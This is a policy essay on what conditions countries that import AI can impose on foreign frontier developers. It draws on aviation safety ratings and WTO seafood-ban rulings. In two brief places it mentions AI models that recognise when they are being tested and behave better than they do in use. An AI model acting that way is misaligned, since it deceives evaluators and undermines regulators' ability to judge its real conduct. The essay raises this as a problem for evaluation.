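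Leicht argues that importers can't escape their dependence by building a domestic replacement, because the cost of catching up rises as the leaders expand. A national developer that stays a little behind can be a useful reserve. But a government that has spent heavily on one may wait too long to admit that the developer won't reach the frontier, and may meanwhile push its hospitals and firms to use worse tools.

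Leicht also expects Washington to intervene. If a foreign rule becomes a serious burden, the developer can ask the US government to threaten the country that made it. Leicht believes the Brussels effect worked best when technology rules, such as the EU's data protection law, attracted little political attention and officials could settle the details quietly. AI rules don't have that advantage, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European control over American AI companies.

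Leicht anticipates the reply that an access condition covers only sales. If a market is too valuable to leave and a separate product for it is too expensive, the condition in effect regulates development, and Washington will treat it that way. The conditions with the most influence abroad are therefore also the most likely to provoke a response, which makes the Brussels effect a weakness as well as a strength.

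Leicht would have importers spend their limited bargaining power on supply. *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three dangers, each with its own remedy:

- A supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker model. The remedy is to be able to switch to another supplier.
- A supplier may ration access when computing power is short. The remedy is to buy from data centres in several places, with some at home.
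- The exporting country may cut off access completely. The remedy is to keep secure domestic computing for defence and other critical uses, and a weaker model from a close ally in reserve.

The June order strengthens the case for this advice, because Leicht had written of a complete cutoff as a distant possibility and a partial one followed within months. The order also shows a limit of supply agreements, since a contract with Anthropic would not have protected a British hospital from an order by Anthropic's own government. Agreements between governments aren't secure either. Leicht praises the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States as a model but notes that it had already stalled.

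The two strategies conflict less than the debate suggests. A hospital that can switch from one developer's model to another's within a week is safer if the first becomes unavailable. That flexibility also makes it easier for the government to tell the first developer to meet a condition or leave. A country that took Leicht's advice on suppliers would therefore gain some of the leverage Leicht thinks it lacks.

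### When a supplier should comply

The dispute becomes easier to follow with a simple model. Let *P* be the yearly profit that a developer would make in a market, and *C* the yearly cost of meeting that market's conditions. The developer complies if

*P* > *C*

and leaves otherwise. *P* excludes the cost of training, which the developer has to pay anyway.

Suppose customers in a small country pay a developer $100 million a year, and serving them costs $60 million. The profit is $40 million. If 40 such countries form a coalition with a common set of conditions, the profit at stake is $1.6 billion. These figures are illustrative.

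| Condition | Yearly cost for one country | Does the developer comply? | Yearly cost for the coalition | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of existing safety reports and a shutdown drill | $2 million | Yes | $5 million | Yes |
| New tests by an external evaluator | $20 million | Yes | $30 million | Yes |
| A separately trained version of the model | $200 million | No | $200 million | Yes |

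The small country can get documents and tests. The coalition can also get a different model, partly because it is larger and partly because its members agree on what they want. If each of the 40 countries demanded its own version, the developer would have to spend $8 billion to keep $1.6 billion of profit, so it would leave them all.

A developer will also think about precedent. It can afford $20 million in tests to stay in a country that brings in $40 million. But suppose that agreeing would lead 10 countries with smaller markets, each worth $15 million in profit, to demand their own tests at the same price. The developer would have to abandon those markets or run them at a loss. It should refuse, because it would be giving up $150 million a year to keep the $20 million left over in the first country. This reason for refusing would largely disappear if all 11 countries accepted the same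 test results.

#### Adding retaliation

Retaliation mainly puts pressure on the importing government. Suppose the small country values the evaluator's tests at $50 million a year because they lower its risk of serious harm. If it insists on the tests, Washington may impose tariffs that would cost the country $400 million a year. The government should drop the condition if it thinks the tariffs are more than 12.5% likely, since 12.5% of $400 million is $50 million.

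The developer can lobby for such a threat. Suppose lobbying in Washington costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of getting a condition removed. Lobbying against the $20 million tests would save the developer an expected $4 million, which is more than the lobbying costs. Lobbying against the $2 million package of documents and a drill would save an expected $400,000, so the developer is better off complying. This agrees with Leicht's prediction that developers will turn to Washington once a rule becomes burdensome, but it implies that they will mostly not lobby against cheap rules.

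A coalition can resist some retaliation if its members share the losses. If the US put tariffs on one member, each of the 40 would contribute $10 million to cover the loss, well below the $50 million that each gains from the tests. The coalition would break even with five members under tariffs and lose with six. Washington could still defeat the coalition by putting tariffs on all 40 members, although American buyers would then pay more for imports from all of them. It could also offer one member a private deal. Leicht considers the temptation to defect a fatal flaw in a much more drastic plan by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten American digital infrastructure. Members of a milder coalition would have less to lose by staying, but they would still be tempted to defect.

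#### Adding an order not to comply

If the US government forbids a developer to supply a model abroad, or to show it to foreign evaluators, the developer can meet the foreign condition only by breaking American law. It would then risk its home market, staff and data centres. No foreign market in this example is worth that risk, so the coalition's $1.6 billion gives the developer only a reason to lobby its own government for an exception.

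The US government could use such an order to stop supply, as it did in June, when no concession by an importer to Anthropic could have restored it. It could instead allow supply but forbid developers to share certain evidence. An importing country that required this evidence would then lose access because of its own rule, unless it had a procedure for accepting a substitute, such as a test of the public version by its own officials.

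### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Canada's experience supports Leicht. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced it would drop the tax. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, and the tax would have cost American companies a lot of money, so both sides had reasons to act as the model predicts. The case is weaker evidence about a safety test that costs a developer a few million dollars.

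The EU has resisted more. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. In September, the Commission nevertheless fined Google €2.95 billion for breaking competition law, and in December it fined X €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms. The EU did not repeal the laws even after the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation.

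The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models on schedule but had not used the strongest of them by early December. American threats may be the reason, but a small office in its first four months of enforcement might have acted no faster without them. The EU did delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, but both European and American companies had wanted the delay.

In July, the Commission was in an awkward position as both a regulator and a would-be customer. It was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos while its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, insisted that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to an Axios story reposted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Days earlier, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry. At least publicly, it had not given up its AI law in exchange for access or membership.

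Smaller markets have had some success with narrower demands. OpenAI, DeepSeek and X all changed their products to end national suspensions. Those changes cost the companies little, which fits the model, and Washington had little reason to defend DeepSeek. These cases therefore don't show that a small country could win an expensive concession from an American developer backed by the US government.

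The June order supports Leicht on the danger of a cutoff, but it gives importers no reason to abandon their own conditions, because users in Britain, the EU and the United States all lost Fable 5 regardless of their AI laws. Allies had little influence over the outcome. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit during the suspension, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive.

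Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access, according to Mondaq. A ruling that limited such orders would help every importer, but courts often defer to the government on national security. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, has suggested diplomacy instead. He told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards and don't have them imposed.

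On this evidence, even a small importing country can probably insist on conditions that reuse existing documents or add inexpensive tests. Getting a developer to change how it trains its models would take a large coalition, which would have to expect the US government to fight it. Leicht is right about demands to change training, but seems too pessimistic about the lighter conditions.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

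Few outsiders know how much profit the leading developers make in each country, so *P* is a guess. American accounting rules require listed companies to separate domestic from foreign revenue, and to report revenue from any foreign country separately if it is material. A coalition's threat would look much stronger if Anthropic's accounts showed that half of its revenue came from abroad than if they showed a tenth.

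Publishing the American review framework would settle Conner's question about whether developers are free to share models with other governments. If they are, an importer that asks for access before release is bargaining with a company; otherwise it is bargaining with the United States, and the size of the importer's market matters much less.

A small country could test the conditions that are easiest to meet by adopting them. It might require copies of incident reports and an unannounced shutdown drill, apply both equally to American and Chinese developers, and see which ones leave. If several large developers left over requirements that take almost no effort to meet, the simple model would be wrong, and the likely explanation would be fear of precedent or pressure from Washington.

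The Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could provide a harder test of importers' leverage. The test would be most informative if the Commission made a burdensome demand, such as withdrawing a model or giving evaluators a version with few safeguards, and the US responded with a threat. If the Commission held firm and the companies complied, Leicht would have underestimated the leverage of the largest importing market. If the Commission backed down, smaller countries could hardly expect to do better alone.

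## Aviation: admitting foreign airlines according to how well their governments supervise them

A small importing country can't inspect every AI developer, but it could judge how well the developers' governments supervise them. The United States and the European Union already do this with foreign airlines, judging the airlines' governments against minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. One proposal for an international AI regime uses the aviation system as its model.

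### How the American programme works

After a foreign airline's plane crashed in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. It visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States and made the checks permanent in 1992, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016).

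The legal basis is the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, under which an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight "critical elements" of good supervision. A government needs:

1. aviation laws;
2. detailed operating regulations;
3. an aviation authority with clear safety functions;
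4. qualified and trained technical staff;
5. guidance, tools and safety information for those staff;
6. procedures for licensing and certifying crews, aircraft and airlines;
7. continuing surveillance of everyone it has approved; and
8. a way of getting safety problems fixed.

A government that meets ICAO's standards on all eight gets a Category 1 rating. One that fails on any of them gets Category 2.

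An assessment normally begins when an airline applies to fly to the United States or to enter a code-share, a deal in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own flight numbers. The FAA asks the aviation authority in the airline's home country to fill in a checklist, then sends a team of inspectors and a lawyer for about a week. In September 2026, a team spent five days in Kazakhstan examining the country's laws and its authority's work, and visited Air Astana, the airline that wants to fly to the United States (Qazinform, *FAA completes five-day aviation safety assessment in Kazakhstan*, 2026). The team then writes a report. If the team has found failings, the authority can use "final discussions" to show what it has corrected before the FAA decides the rating.

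Governments know in advance when the FAA will visit, so a regulator may look better during the visit than at other times, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* reports that before an FAA visit in November 2026, India's regulator had carried out two rounds of airline inspections and planned a third. The FAA partly compensates by reviewing each rated country's risk at least once a year, using ICAO audits, aircraft inspections and complaints.

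Under Category 2, a country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States, with closer FAA inspection, but can't add any. Airlines that don't already fly to the United States can't start. The rating doesn't restrict domestic flights or flights to other countries. Under FAA guidance, existing code-shares can also continue, but when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, it stopped U.S. airlines from selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes.

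A freeze puts pressure on the foreign government without stranding passengers, though it is an odd response to inadequate supervision because the same planes keep landing. An importing country could copy it for AI by leaving a developer's current models on sale and refusing new ones until the developer's government improved its oversight. Hospitals and banks would not suddenly lose their tools. But the freeze would hurt them sooner than it hurts air travellers, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while an airliner can fly for decades.

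### Mexico's 28 months in Category 2

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded Mexico on 25 May 2021, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Airways' *FAA Returns Mexico to Highest Safety Category* reports that the FAA had found 12 problems, including shortcomings in the authority's technical expertise and record-keeping. Mexico later improved its aircraft inspections and pilots' medical checks.

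The FAA sent experts several times to help Mexico and restored its Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). That was almost 28 months after the downgrade. Mexico recovered from an earlier downgrade, around 2010, in only about four months, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2021).

Mexican airlines lost business because of their government's failings. Aeromexico couldn't use newly delivered planes on American routes, and Volaris had to postpone new American routes. A Mexican study cited by AirInsight estimated that the airlines had lost about $450 million in revenue and up to 2.3 million passengers by 2022. In June 2023, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that the loss exceeded $1 billion. The chamber represents the industry, so its figure may be high,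 but it also covers a longer period.

Mexico could lose the rating again. In 2026, the FAA made 21 observations in a new audit of 339 items, and Mexico expects the result in February 2027, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026).

India's downgrade shows that two auditors can disagree even when they use the same standards. ICAO raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012 and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them, but the FAA audited India the next month and downgraded it in January 2014 (ETV Bharat, *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards*, 2026). The FAA had found 31 issues, including a need for more and better-trained full-time inspectors, according to Aaj English TV. ICAO had been following up the two concerns, whereas the FAA looked at the whole system. Countries that want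 to accept each other's AI evaluations would need to agree on what an evaluation covers as well as on the standard.

India regained Category 1 in April 2015, after about 15 months.

### The EU's list of banned airlines

Before 2006, each EU country decided for itself which foreign airlines to ban. In 2005, some countries banned an airline, which then flew to the nearest airports that would accept it and bused its passengers across the border. The airline's home country retaliated against airlines from the countries that had banned it. After a series of fatal crashes that year, the EU adopted a common list of banned airlines, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). A single country's AI ban could fail in the same way if its firms bought access through a reseller in a neighboring country.

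| | American programme | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it judges | Governments | Single airlines or governments |
| Existing flights | Continue at current levels | Stop, including flights over the EU |
| Main evidence | A week's visit, ICAO audits | ICAO audits, inspections of aircraft at airports, accident information |
| Who decides | The FAA | The European Commission, advised by a committee of national experts |

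The EU currently bans 154 airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose governments the Commission considers inadequate at supervising airlines (KT Press, *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies*, 2026). Another 22 are Russian, and the Commission banned the other six individually. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo can fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft (Al Bayan's *تحديث أوروبي جديد لقائمة السلامة الجوية يشمل 154 شركة محظورة* (2026) has the breakdown).

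The EU bans all Angolan airlines except TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. An AI regime could likewise admit a careful developer from a country with weak oversight. The importing country would then have to examine that developer directly, which judging governments was meant to make unnecessary.

An airline facing a ban has at least 10 working days to comment and can ask for a hearing. To get off the list, the airline or its government must send the Commission evidence that both can apply international standards, as EUbusiness explains. If the evidence is good enough, the Commission proposes to the expert committee that the airline be removed. The ordinary procedure takes at least six weeks. Even after removal, the airline can't fly to Europe without its own safety authorisation from the EU's aviation safety agency, which every foreign airline has needed since 2014.

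Removal can take decades. Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the first list in 2006 and stayed on the list until June 2026. Shortly before their removal, the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation (2026).

### Whether the measures made flying safer

Crashes are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of most ratings directly. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. At that rate, a country whose airlines made 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about once in 48 years. Researchers therefore mostly study supervision, faults found on aircraft, or differences among many countries.

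In *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the FAA points out that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, whereas 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, the passing grade, by 2022. But since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from its ratings if their airlines no longer serve the American market and their authorities have little contact with the agency. Some governments may therefore have left the list of failures by giving up on the American market rather than by improving their supervision.

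The European Commission's evaluation used documents, interviews, a survey and three case studies. Its best figure comes from airport inspections of foreign aircraft, where the average score for faults fell 61%, from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. The evaluation had no control group, and a ban can lower the average without making any airline safer. If nine airlines score 0.6 and one scores 5, banning the worst one lowers the average from 1.04 to 0.6, even though the other nine haven't changed.

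In Kazakhstan, one of the case studies, officials and airlines said the ban had made air safety a political priority for years and led to major reforms. This is believable evidence that the ban affected supervision. However, the Commission chose three countries whose airlines had come off the list, so the case studies couldn't show how often a ban fails. According to the evaluation, several countries listed in 2006 were still on the list in 2019.

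*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that countries that complied more with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. This suggests that ICAO's audits measure something relevant to safety, but a correlation can't establish that a downgrade or ban saves lives. IATA reports that airlines that had passed its own audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for others, but safer airlines may be more likely to seek the audit.

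The economic studies have stronger designs, but they measure the costs of downgrades and bans rather than the effects on safety. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared six countries that the FAA had downgraded with 12 others between 1994 and 2018. They used the effect on passenger numbers to estimate that Malaysia's 2019 downgrade could cost its economy 722.5 million ringgit. They also describe a study of the Philippines by Manuela and de Vera, which found that the FAA's 2008 downgrade did little damage to aviation but that the EU's 2010 ban significantly reduced tourism. These costs explain why governments respond to downgrades and bans.

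There is fairly good evidence that the measures push some governments to improve their supervision, but much weaker evidence that they prevent crashes.

### Whether ratings follow commerce or diplomacy

A downgrade can help the rating country's own airlines. A Mexican study reported by Aviación al Día (2022) found that American airlines had 71.5% of scheduled international passenger traffic, more than before 2020, and attributed the increase mainly to the downgrade. The pandemic makes the figures hard to interpret, since the American share was 86.4% in the same period of 2021. The benefit to American airlines also doesn't prove that the downgrade was commercially motivated, and Mexico did have to correct specific failings.

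The suspicion that diplomacy influences the EU's list is strongest for Russia. The EU listed 21 Russian airlines in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, denied that this was another sanction and said the EU did not mix safety with politics, according to Euro2day's *Μπλόκο σε 21 ρωσικές αεροπορικές εταιρίες από την Κομισιόν*. The EU's stated reason was that Russia had let its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. That is a serious breach of the Chicago Convention and would justify a ban in peacetime too.

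Favouritism would be harder to spot in decisions not to act. The Commission warns some governments confidentially before it considers a ban, so outsiders can't tell whether friendly countries get more warnings. The FAA may also face pressure to be lenient. Since 2022, it has frozen a country's services as soon as it tells the country about a safety concern and a reassessment, partly to protect itself from outside pressure to delay.

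ICAO's published scores provide an independent comparison with the FAA's ratings. Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7% to 61.9% in an audit in late 2025, but the country still had the FAA's Category 1 rating when La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI* reported the result. This gives Costa Rica's rivals grounds to ask the FAA for an explanation. It doesn't prove favouritism, because ICAO also examines subjects the FAA leaves out, such as airports and air traffic control.

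### What AI has and what it lacks

Governments agreed on aviation standards through ICAO before they began rating one another, so a downgraded country can't easily dismiss the rules as foreign. The standards are also detailed enough for ICAO's auditors to ask at least 851 questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. Governments have no such agreement on AI, and even the EU and South Korea use different computing thresholds. An importing country that rated American oversight today would have to invent its own test, and the US government could reject it.

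Governments also share the results of aviation audits, though they needed some pressure to do so. In 2006 they agreed that ICAO would name any country that had not consented to disclosure within two years, according to FlightGlobal. All had consented by mid-2008. A government could still publish as little as a one-page chart, but officials of other governments could read the full report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Limited publication with full access for other governments would also suit audits of how governments supervise AI developers, but no comparable audits currently exist.

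Aviation regulators can learn which failures matter from long accident records. Investigators of the 2005 crashes, for example, traced them partly to poor supervision by national authorities. AI has only a few years of incidents, some of which developers discovered months after they happened. Nobody can yet repeat Spence's comparison for AI, because there are no scores for government oversight and no consistent count of the harm.

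Some companies that sell access to their AI models want to enter foreign markets, as airlines do. But a bad rating for the developer's government would do little to stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

Even for paid services, the pressure might not lead governments to supervise AI developers better. Most countries have airlines that want to land abroad, so a government that rates others unfairly risks being rated unfairly in return. Few countries export frontier models, so importers have less to offer or withhold. Mexico's airlines also had a strong reason to want a better regulator at home, because they couldn't expand in the United States without one. An American AI developer could instead ask the US government to retaliate, as Leicht warns.

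## Seafood import bans and what trade law allows

A country may be breaking international trade law if it refuses a product because of how a foreign company made it. Many AI safety conditions carry this risk because they concern how foreign developers train, test and protect their models. The best-known rulings on such conditions concern a United States ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats endangered sea turtles. The United States lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), rewrote its guidelines, and then won with the ban still in place.

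### The shrimp and turtle case

Sea turtles drown in the nets that shrimp boats drag behind them. A turtle excluder device is a grid inside the net that lets shrimp through and steers turtles out through an opening. US rules issued in 1987 required American shrimp boats to use these devices, or to limit how long they dragged their nets, in areas where many turtles were dying.

In 1989, Congress extended the policy to imports. The WTO's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998) explains that the law, Section 609, banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles unless the US government had certified the exporting country. A country could qualify if its fishing posed no threat to turtles. Otherwise, its programme and the rate at which its boats caught turtles both had to be comparable to those of the United States.

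The State Department first applied the ban only to 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. In December 1995, a US court ordered it to apply the ban worldwide by May 1996, which gave other countries only four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

WTO rules generally forbid import bans but allow exceptions, for example to protect health or conserve natural resources. A country that relies on an exception must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries in the same situation, or that is really a disguised restriction on trade. In October 1998, the WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, accepted that the turtle ban served a legitimate purpose but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly:

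- American officials certified a country only if its rules were essentially the same as the American ones, although Section 609 asked only for a comparable programme.
- They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used an excluder device.
- The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but had not offered the four complainants talks before imposing the ban.
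- The complainants had had much less time to adapt. The WTO's guide *Understanding the WTO* adds that they had not received the technical and financial help given to Caribbean countries.

The Appellate Body said that perhaps the most conspicuous flaw in the American import ban was the pressure it put on other governments to adopt American policy. The United States had refused some shrimp even though it was caught with the right device. Buying that shrimp would not have harmed turtles, so the Appellate Body inferred that the United States was more concerned with getting other governments to copy its law than with protecting turtles.

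### Why "comparable in effectiveness" passed

The United States kept both Section 609 and the ban. In July 1999, the State Department issued new guidelines that let it certify a country that didn't require excluder devices, if the country showed that its own programme protected turtles about as well. Officials had to consider differences in fishing conditions, as well as other measures the country took, such as protecting nesting beaches. If they expected to refuse a country, they had to explain why and suggest what it could do to qualify. The United States also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

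Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States was still setting the terms alone and that the guidelines ignored conditions in Malaysia, where boats fishing for other species caught the turtles. The Appellate Body rejected these arguments in its second *United States* shrimp report (2001). It reasoned that a country may make access to its market depend on an exporting country's policies, because the exceptions would otherwise be almost useless. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so nobody could know whether American officials would have treated it inflexibly.

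The outcome depended on who chooses the method. A rule of "the same as ours" requires an exporting country to copy the importer's method even if another would suit its waters better. If the rule is instead "comparable in effectiveness", the exporter can choose any method that achieves the result the importer sets. Officials then have to examine whether a different programme works, which American officials did not do before 1998.

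The United States had to make a serious effort to negotiate a treaty with Malaysia and its neighbours, comparable to its effort in the Americas. It didn't have to conclude one, since requiring one would have let any of those countries veto the ban by refusing to sign. The Appellate Body upheld the ban only for as long as the effort continued.

The ban was upheld, but it put little pressure on at least some exporters. *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (Srivastava and Ahuja, 2002) found that its economic effect on India's shrimp exports was negligible.

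### The marine mammal rule in 2026

The United States now uses the same test on a much larger scale to protect whales, dolphins and seals. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure more marine mammals than US standards allow. The government did not fully apply this ban for more than 50 years. It issued detailed rules in 2016 after a lawsuit, then exempted exporters for nine years. Another lawsuit in 2024 led to a settlement with firm deadlines, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Opinion and Order* (2026).

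NOAA Fisheries, the agency in charge, lists the foreign fisheries that export to the United States and classifies each by how likely its gear is to harm marine mammals. The exporting country's government then applies for a comparability finding. It must show that it prohibits the deliberate killing of marine mammals during fishing and that its rules are comparable in effectiveness to American rules. Countries must reapply every four years and send a progress report every two, according to the National Sea Grant Law Center's *MMPA Import Provisions*. NOAA Fisheries can withdraw a finding at any time if the basis for it no longer holds.

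In September 2025, NOAA Fisheries announced decisions on about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations. It refused 240 fisheries, or roughly 10%, from 46 nations. It approved every fishery in 89 nations, some in 34, and none in 12 (NOAA Fisheries, 2025). The import bans began on 1 January 2026. The agency has since updated its decisions for New Caledonia, Grenada, Ireland and Suriname and now approves all their fisheries, according to its *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*.

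Judging individual fisheries is more precise than giving a whole country one rating, which is how the FAA handles aviation. China and South Korea lost access for some of their fisheries but kept it for others. An AI regulator could similarly accept, for example, another government's oversight of models that run on the developer's machines but not its oversight of open-weight models.

#### Lawsuits from both sides

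American seafood companies sued in October 2025 over import bans on swimming crabs from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They said the bans could remove nearly 90% of the US supply of blue swimming crab, according to WBOC's *NOAA lifts crab import bans from key countries*. One company, Phillips Foods, earned almost $180 million a year from these fisheries' crab and related products.

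The companies also argued that NOAA Fisheries had looked for American-style regulations instead of conservation results (WBOC's *Eastern Shore seafood companies say potential crab import bans could threaten jobs*). This complaint resembles the fault the WTO found in 1998, even though the marine mammal rule already used the words "comparable in effectiveness". Officials can return to comparing regulations because they find it easier than measuring dolphin deaths.

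The government settled, and the court paused the crab bans while the agency looked at more evidence. In May 2026, the agency approved the crab fisheries of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam but again refused those of the Philippines. Conservation groups had asked the court to enforce the original deadline, but by August all parties agreed there was nothing left to decide. By then, the same groups had filed a new case against approvals for fisheries in eight places, including Norway and the United Kingdom.

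An AI regulator should expect similar lawsuits. A country's hospitals and banks could sue, as the crab importers did, if the regulator refused a model they relied on, and safety groups could sue if it approved a model on weak evidence.

#### What a ban did in New Zealand

An earlier case raises doubts about how much a ban changes conduct abroad. In 2022, a US court ordered a ban on certain New Zealand fish to protect the Māui dolphin. *Opinion and Order* (Choe-Groves, 2026) cites a New Zealand official's testimony that the government changed none of the relevant fishing measures during the 17 months of the ban. The United States bought only about 8% of New Zealand's wild-caught finfish exports.

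The conservation group in the case replies that New Zealand acted faster when first threatened with a ban, then waited for new American findings to end the ban. The official also said that a past review of the dolphin rules had taken about two and a half years, so 17 months may have been too short a test. Judge Choe-Groves allowed the group's latest lawsuit to continue, reasoning that losing American sales could plausibly affect New Zealand's fishing. The judge refused to order another immediate ban.

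### Is a model a good or a service?

The shrimp rulings interpret the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods. Services have a separate WTO agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and governments have not settled which one applies to AI models. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that WTO talks on this question for digital products were still going on after 25 years.

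A model that a developer runs abroad and sells through an API looks like a service, while a robot with a model inside is a good. Downloaded weights are the hardest to classify, because the user receives a lasting copy but no physical object crosses the border. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that treating generative AI in general as a good is untenable, and analyses it as a service.

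Whether access to AI counts as a good or a service affects how much freedom an importing country has. For goods, a ban is unlawful unless an exception covers it. For services, a country must treat suppliers from all WTO members equally, but it has to open its market only in the sectors it listed, subject to any limits it wrote down. Most of these lists date from the 1990s and don't mention AI, although a model might count as data processing or another computer service.

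Some countries promised more access to their services markets than they realised. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, about 30% of market-access commitments for services sold across borders contain no limits, and negotiators considered such trade insignificant for most sectors. A ban in a sector that a country opened without limits could break its commitments. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the WTO treated an American ban as a quota of zero.

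AI laws already raise these questions. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU AI Act's outright bans could conflict with the services agreement and with the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules for goods. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that WTO members also discuss AI rules in their committee on technical barriers.

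### Which exceptions could cover an AI condition

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in a legal appendix to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, argue that controls on AI imports are at first sight compatible with trade law, if trade law applies to AI at all. The trade agreements on goods and services have similar exceptions, and both forbid unjustifiable discrimination, so the reasoning of the shrimp rulings would probably also apply to a model sold as a service.

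| Exception | What it might cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Models that help people make biological weapons or attack hospitals | The country must show that the condition is necessary |
| Public morals and, for services, public order | Sexual images of children; perhaps AI agents that disrupt essential services | Public order requires a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society |
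| Essential security | Models that could disable military systems | The agreements limit it to certain situations, such as war or another international emergency |

The life and health exception fits frontier safety best, but it is harder to satisfy than the exception for exhaustible natural resources, which justified the turtle ban. A health measure has to be necessary, while a measure under the natural resources exception only has to relate to conservation. According to Trager and colleagues, WTO judges weigh the importance of the interest, how much the measure contributes to protecting it, how far the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

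Trager and colleagues think it is safe to assume that AI safety is important enough that it could justify restricting trade, but that how much the controls contribute to safety, and whether less restrictive alternatives exist, depend on how a government designs them. A developer's government could argue that an evaluation contributes little if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in use. It could also argue that the regulator should have allowed access through an API with safeguards instead of refusing the model altogether. Allowing staged access would answer the second objection.

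*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a further defence, the precautionary principle, which lets a state act before there is clear evidence of a risk. This might help a country that can't prove how likely an AI catastrophe is, but it would not excuse unequal treatment. The United States lost in 1998 because it treated countries unequally, even though the Appellate Body accepted its reasons for protecting turtles.

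The security exception in WTO agreements is narrower than its opening words suggest. Trager and colleagues quote those words, which let a state take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but the agreements then list the situations in which the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether one of those situations existed. A general worry about a chatbot from a friendly country would probably not qualify.

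### What source-code clauses let a regulator inspect

Some newer trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a condition of selling it. Meltzer (2023) explains in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* that exceptions let governments pursue other legitimate aims, such as protecting consumers and privacy.

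The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also protects only owners from member countries, so an American or Chinese developer couldn't rely on it directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects algorithms as well as code, but it lets a regulator require a company to hand over either for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks.

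Most of the evidence an AI regulator needs is not source code:

| What the regulator asks for | Would a source-code clause prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Test results, incident reports and the unredacted risk report | No |
| Tests through an API, including on a version with few safeguards | No, because the code stays with the developer |
| Training code from every developer before launch | Probably, if the agreement covers the software and the developer |
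| Training code while investigating a particular incident | No, if the agreement has an exception for investigations |
| Model weights | Unclear, because weights are numbers produced by training, not written instructions |

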